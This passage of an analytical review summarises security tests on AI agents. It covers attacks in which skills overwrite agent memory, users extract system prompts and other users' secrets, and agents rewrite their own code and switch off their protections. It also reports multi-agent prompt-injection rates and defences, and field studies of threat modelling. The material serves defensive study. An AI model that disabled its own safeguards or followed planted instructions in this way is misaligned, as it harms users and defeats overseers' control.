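| A skill overwrites the agent's memory | Open | – | Open | Open |
| A user lists the agent's other contacts | Open | Open | Held | Open |
| The agent rewrites its own code | Open | Held | Held | Held |
| A user extracts the system prompt | Open | Held | Held | Open |
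| A user reads secrets in the program's environment | Open | Held | Held | Held |
| A user obtains stored credentials | Open | Held | Held | Held |
| The agent switches off its own protections | Open | Open | Held | Held |
| The agent messages a stranger | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| The agent fetches any web address | Open | Open | Open | Held |
| A user deletes entries from the log | Open | Open | Held | Open |
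| A skill evades the security audit | Open | – | – | Open |
| Attacks that worked | 16 of 16 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 15 | 11 of 16 |

IronClaw's result is partly due to its smaller feature set, since four attacks targeted features it lacks. Nanobot did about as well, although security was not its main design goal. NemoClaw's container protected the computer and the agent's settings but did little to protect users from one another, because the OpenClaw inside it was unchanged.

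All four agents let one user obtain another user's secret, and all four could message strangers. They are designed to reply to people who contact them, but nothing outside the model restricts them to that. The email assistant's recipient check would be an example of the missing control.

### Two weaknesses in the architecture

The first weakness is that all four agents put trusted and untrusted data into one context. An operating system gives each running program its own memory, so programs can exchange data only through explicit channels. None of the agents deliberately separates the results of its tool calls in this way, though some separation happens by accident when an agent condenses a long context.

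The agents also failed to keep different users' sessions apart. In the test, one user told the agent a secret and another user asked for it. The researchers describe this attack as very straightforward and say it let them extract other sessions completely.

The second weakness is that the agents process incoming messages and check access to files in the same program, with the same privileges. If an attacker gains influence over the message processing, no code with higher privileges protects the access checks. OpenClaw, for example, could replace part of its own code, and after a restart it ran without the security measures that the attacker had removed.

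Pirch and colleagues say this second weakness affects all four agents, but the claim fits NemoClaw less well. They report that NemoClaw's container restricts which paths the agent can write to, and that the attempts to change its code and its configuration both failed.

### Configuration and choice of model

The researchers kept the recommended default settings wherever possible, because ordinary users do the same. They made an exception for Nanobot by switching on its sandbox, which is off by default but recommended in the project's documentation. All five attacks that a sandbox should stop then failed against Nanobot. The same five worked against OpenClaw, which ran without a sandbox, as it does by default. Part of the difference between the two agents may therefore come from this one setting.

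Small errors also mattered. IronClaw's sandbox left its configuration exposed, and NemoClaw's left the system prompt exposed. OpenClaw's audit tool recognised a risky command written one way but missed other valid forms of it, much as Copilot's link filter did in EchoLeak. Pirch and colleagues conclude that secure operation takes detailed knowledge and careful configuration, but they didn't test an expert's configuration.

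They repeated the attacks on OpenClaw and IronClaw with three other models.

| Model | Attacks that worked on OpenClaw | Attacks that worked on IronClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 16 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11 | 7, one of them after rewording |
| GPT-5.5 | 5 | 6 |

OpenClaw's total of successful attacks fell by more than two thirds with GPT-5.5. The researchers say that the choice of model has a negligible effect on a substantial part of the attacks, but that is a fair description only of IronClaw. To save money, they did not rework the attacks that failed on OpenClaw, so some of those might succeed with different wording. The refusals were also incomplete. In IronClaw, GPT-5.5 looked up another user's secret as asked and then blanked it out in the reply. OpenClaw's "16 of 16" result measures what its own software prevents, which is very little, and does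 not predict the result for every model.

### Remedies, and what stays insecure

To address the shared context, Pirch and colleagues suggest giving each tool call its own context, with only the data it needs and explicit channels in and out. Labels would record where each piece of text came from, and each user would have a separate session store and workspace. For file access, they want skills to declare the permissions they need and the agent software to check them at every call. File writes, shell commands, network requests and credentials would go through narrow interfaces that a skill can't replace. Logs would accept new entries but no deletions.

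They also argue that combining the protections already present in the four agents would improve security without any new research. The results partly support this. At least one agent's protection held against ten of the 16 attacks, but no agent had a working protection to copy for the other six, which include the two that worked on every agent.

The paper says that some abilities of agents "remain insecure by design", but it never lists them. The closest passage compares prompt injection with an old type of attack that got programs to run data as if it were code. Processors now mark areas of memory as either data or code. Language models have no dependable equivalent, so an agent that reads outside text and acts on it will remain open to manipulation. The proposed remedies limit what a manipulated model can do.

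### Fourteen attacks on a system of six agents

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, tested a system of agents that pass work to one another to analyse companies' financial filings. An orchestrator assigns the tasks, and five other agents retrieve documents, run calculations, analyse data, check the results against regulations and write the output.

They defined 14 types of attack and wrote 50 texts for each. An attempt succeeded if the target agent did something outside its permitted scope. With only system prompts telling the agents to reject unauthorised requests, 31.2% of attempts succeeded. Paul and Nandy then added four defences:

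- Each message between agents carries a signature and a record of its origin.
- A filter at every agent's boundary checks format and length, and a classifier looks for instructions.
- A gateway outside the model limits each agent to the tools its role requires.
- A monitor looks for unusual patterns in the messages.

The table shows the success rate of attacks by the route they took.

| Defence | User input | Tool outputs | Messages between agents | Manipulated orchestrator |
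|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompts only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signed messages | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Filters at each boundary | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Tools limited by role | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Monitoring | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

The published overall rate with all four defences is 4.2%, but the last row averages 3.2% under the paper's stated equal weighting of the 14 attack types. The rates also don't fit the number of attempts. Four attack types with 50 texts each make 200 attempts, so a 4.6% rate would mean 9.2 successes. Pooling the three tested models makes 600 attempts, and still no whole number of successes gives a rate that rounds to 4.6%. The paper doesn't describe another way of counting.

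For each attack type, Paul and Nandy report the highest rate among the three 2024 models, so the figures are a worst case for those models. With 50 attempts, a rate near 48% also has a margin of error of about 14 points, which makes the ranking of individual attacks uncertain.

The testers didn't adapt the attacks to the defences. They revised texts that failed in early rounds to get past the system prompts, then used the same fixed set against the four defences. Paul and Nandy acknowledge that an attacker who adapts might do better. Nasr and colleagues broke most of 12 published defences by adapting their attacks, so the low rates for the classifier and the monitor deserve the least trust. The limit on tools should hold up best because it doesn't depend on the wording of an attack. In the tests, it stopped every attempt to use a tool outside an agent's role, but on its own it reduced the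 success rate of attacks through tool outputs only from 43% to 34%, since an agent can also misuse the tools it is allowed.

Two results in the table are hard to explain. The boundary filters inspect messages between agents, yet the rate for those messages stays at exactly 31%. Signatures cut it to 2.8%. Paul and Nandy reason that planted instructions can't forge a signature, but a misled agent still signs its own messages validly, as in Christian Schneider's customer service scenario. The reduction would make sense if the testers had inserted unsigned messages directly into the channel, but Paul and Nandy don't say how the messages were delivered.

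The paper's figure of "67% of agents" being vulnerable refers to four of the six agents in one system, not to agents in general. The list of attacks names four agents as specific targets: the orchestrator and the agents for retrieval, code and analysis. Only the two attacks aimed at "any" agent could have reached the other two agents, which may have passed because they faced fewer attacks.

A low success rate can also mean that the agent never encountered the attack. *From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026), a study of how moving to multi-agent web systems changes exposure to attack, therefore records whether the planted content reached the agent in each run. If it didn't, and the agent gave no warning, the run counts as inconclusive. Paul and Nandy don't report whether planted content reached the agent.

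The paper reports that the defences add 225 milliseconds to a task with 15 messages, an increase of 4.7%. It doesn't report how many legitimate tasks the protected system still completed. The classifier wrongly flags 2.3% of harmless content. If that is the rate per message and the errors are independent, about 29% of harmless tasks with 15 messages would have at least one message wrongly flagged.

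### Function calling and MCP in 2025

*Bridging AI and Software Security* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the way an agent connects to its tools affects its security. With function calling, the agent's own software defines the tools, passes their descriptions to the model and runs them. With MCP, a separate server runs them. The tests, run in July 2025, covered both methods with 3,250 attack scenarios, seven models, equivalent banking and healthcare tools, and default settings. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, judged the results and agreed well with human experts on a sample of 300.

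| Attacks | Function calling | MCP |
|---|---|---|
| All | 73.5% | 62.6% |
| On the surrounding software | 88.0% | 57% |
| On the model | 59% | 68.3% |

Gasmi and colleagues attribute the difference to structure. Function calling keeps the tool list, the decisions and the execution in one place, so an attacker who alters a tool call can affect everything. MCP separates execution but passes more text to the model. Some of the attacks on software assume the attacker can already intercept traffic between the agent and its tools, so the 88% doesn't apply to an attacker who can only send email.

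The figures are also inconsistent with each other. For simple attacks, which use one technique against one part of the system, one passage gives success rates of 56% for function calling and 60% for MCP, but a later passage gives 45.3% and 38.7%, which reverses the order.

The best-known result, that chains of five steps succeed 91% to 96% of the time, conflicts with the paper's definition, under which each step can run only if the previous one worked. Longer chains should therefore succeed less often. If each step worked half the time, all five would succeed in about 3% of attempts, while at least one would succeed in about 97%, which is much closer to the published figures. The judge may have counted a chain as successful if any part of it worked.

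Whether an agent uses function calling or MCP is also less informative about its design than it was in 2025. Pirch and colleagues note that agents increasingly connect to tools directly instead of going through MCP as the single interface where rules could apply. Gasmi and colleagues tested models that are now several generations old, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5.

Later work casts doubt on general rankings of architectures. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) notes that existing benchmarks don't vary design choices systematically. The study varied agents' roles, connections and memory across six models, and the safest arrangement in one environment was the riskiest in another, according to the researchers' summary post of the same name. The tests used harmful requests from users, not planted text, but they give teams a reason to test their own designs instead of choosing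 one by its published average.

### Does threat modelling change what organisations do?

Tests like these find weaknesses in products, but they don't show whether an organisation that studies its own design goes on to fix anything. The best field evidence on that comes from New York City Cyber Command, which defends the city government's computer systems. Stevens, Votipka and colleagues taught threat modelling to 25 of its 67 staff in 2017 and described the work in *The Battle for New York* (2018). None of the 25 had applied a threat modelling method before.

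The staff learned a method called Center of Gravity, which began as a military strategy. Each person names an objective and the one asset that everything else depends on. They then list what that asset does, what it needs, what would leave each need unmet and who could cause that. Finally, they write a defence plan. After an hour of training, each person applied the method to their own job in an hour-long session. They finished the analysis in 37 minutes on average.

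The 25 plans contained 147 measures. Stevens and colleagues describe 64% of these as new, but by the participants' count 33% were new and 31% improved something that already existed. Two of the organisation's leaders judged that 24 of the 25 plans would address the threats they named, but only 16 had enough detail to act on. One of the other nine listed "better change control" without specifying what should change.

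After 30 days, 21 of the 25 said they had carried out at least one of their measures, and 20 still used the ideas in their routine work. Within a week of the sessions, six of them had turned a meeting room wall into a board of urgent priorities, which they worked through in two-week periods. Managers later moved the board into project management software.

The researchers checked records from the 120 days after the training and measured the results of three changes:

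- Staff installed 1,331 sensors on computers that nobody had been monitoring, and the sensors revealed 541 intrusion attempts.
- They required a second login step for 80 accounts. It stopped attackers from taking over five privileged accounts.
- They invited outside researchers to test a public website for 24 hours, and the researchers found three unknown flaws.

The records are good evidence that the plans led to action, because they confirm it independently of the surveys. They are weaker evidence that threat modelling was the reason, since there was no comparison group, the staff volunteered, and managers took an interest throughout. A second login step and wider monitoring are standard advice, so an ordinary security checklist might have produced the same changes. Stevens and colleagues reply that the organisation already followed the relevant standards and still hadn't adopted these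 measures. The count of 541 also depends on sensor placement, and nobody knows how many intrusions the same computers had suffered before.

### Teams that build agents

Nobody seems to have published an equivalent field study on AI agents. The nearest is by Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues, in which seven developers read about three threat modelling methods and then rated them. The developers said that before using one, they would want links to their ticketing system, clear owners, templates and a short training session. The researchers describe these answers as initial perceptions, not evidence of lasting adoption.

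*The Perils of Agency* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2026) describes in more detail how developers handle risks without an established method. It draws on interviews with 35 IBM developers, each from a different team building an agent product. The developers prioritised risks that threatened the product's performance, adoption or legal compliance. Twenty-two mentioned the engineering effort needed to reduce risks, and 15 described having limited responsibility for risks in parts that other teams had built or that they saw as someone else's job. One team depended on a tool with a known vulnerability that the tool's owners didn't consider a priority.

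Many of the developers' controls resemble the design changes that threat modelling would suggest. Fifteen developers described fixing some of the agent's actions or output formats in advance, nine limited its access to data and tools, and seven required a person to approve or revise its actions. Eight worried that agents would break their rules, which teams typically wrote into prompts, and one said that "the constraints are not really constraints".

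The developers also lacked reliable ways to check whether their controls worked. These interviews cover one company, and the counts show only who raised a topic, so they don't measure how common it is. To test whether threat modelling would help such teams, researchers could have some teams do it while the others work as usual. After a few months, they could run the same known attacks against every team's agent, as Pirch and colleagues did with OpenClaw and its rivals, and compare how many still worked.
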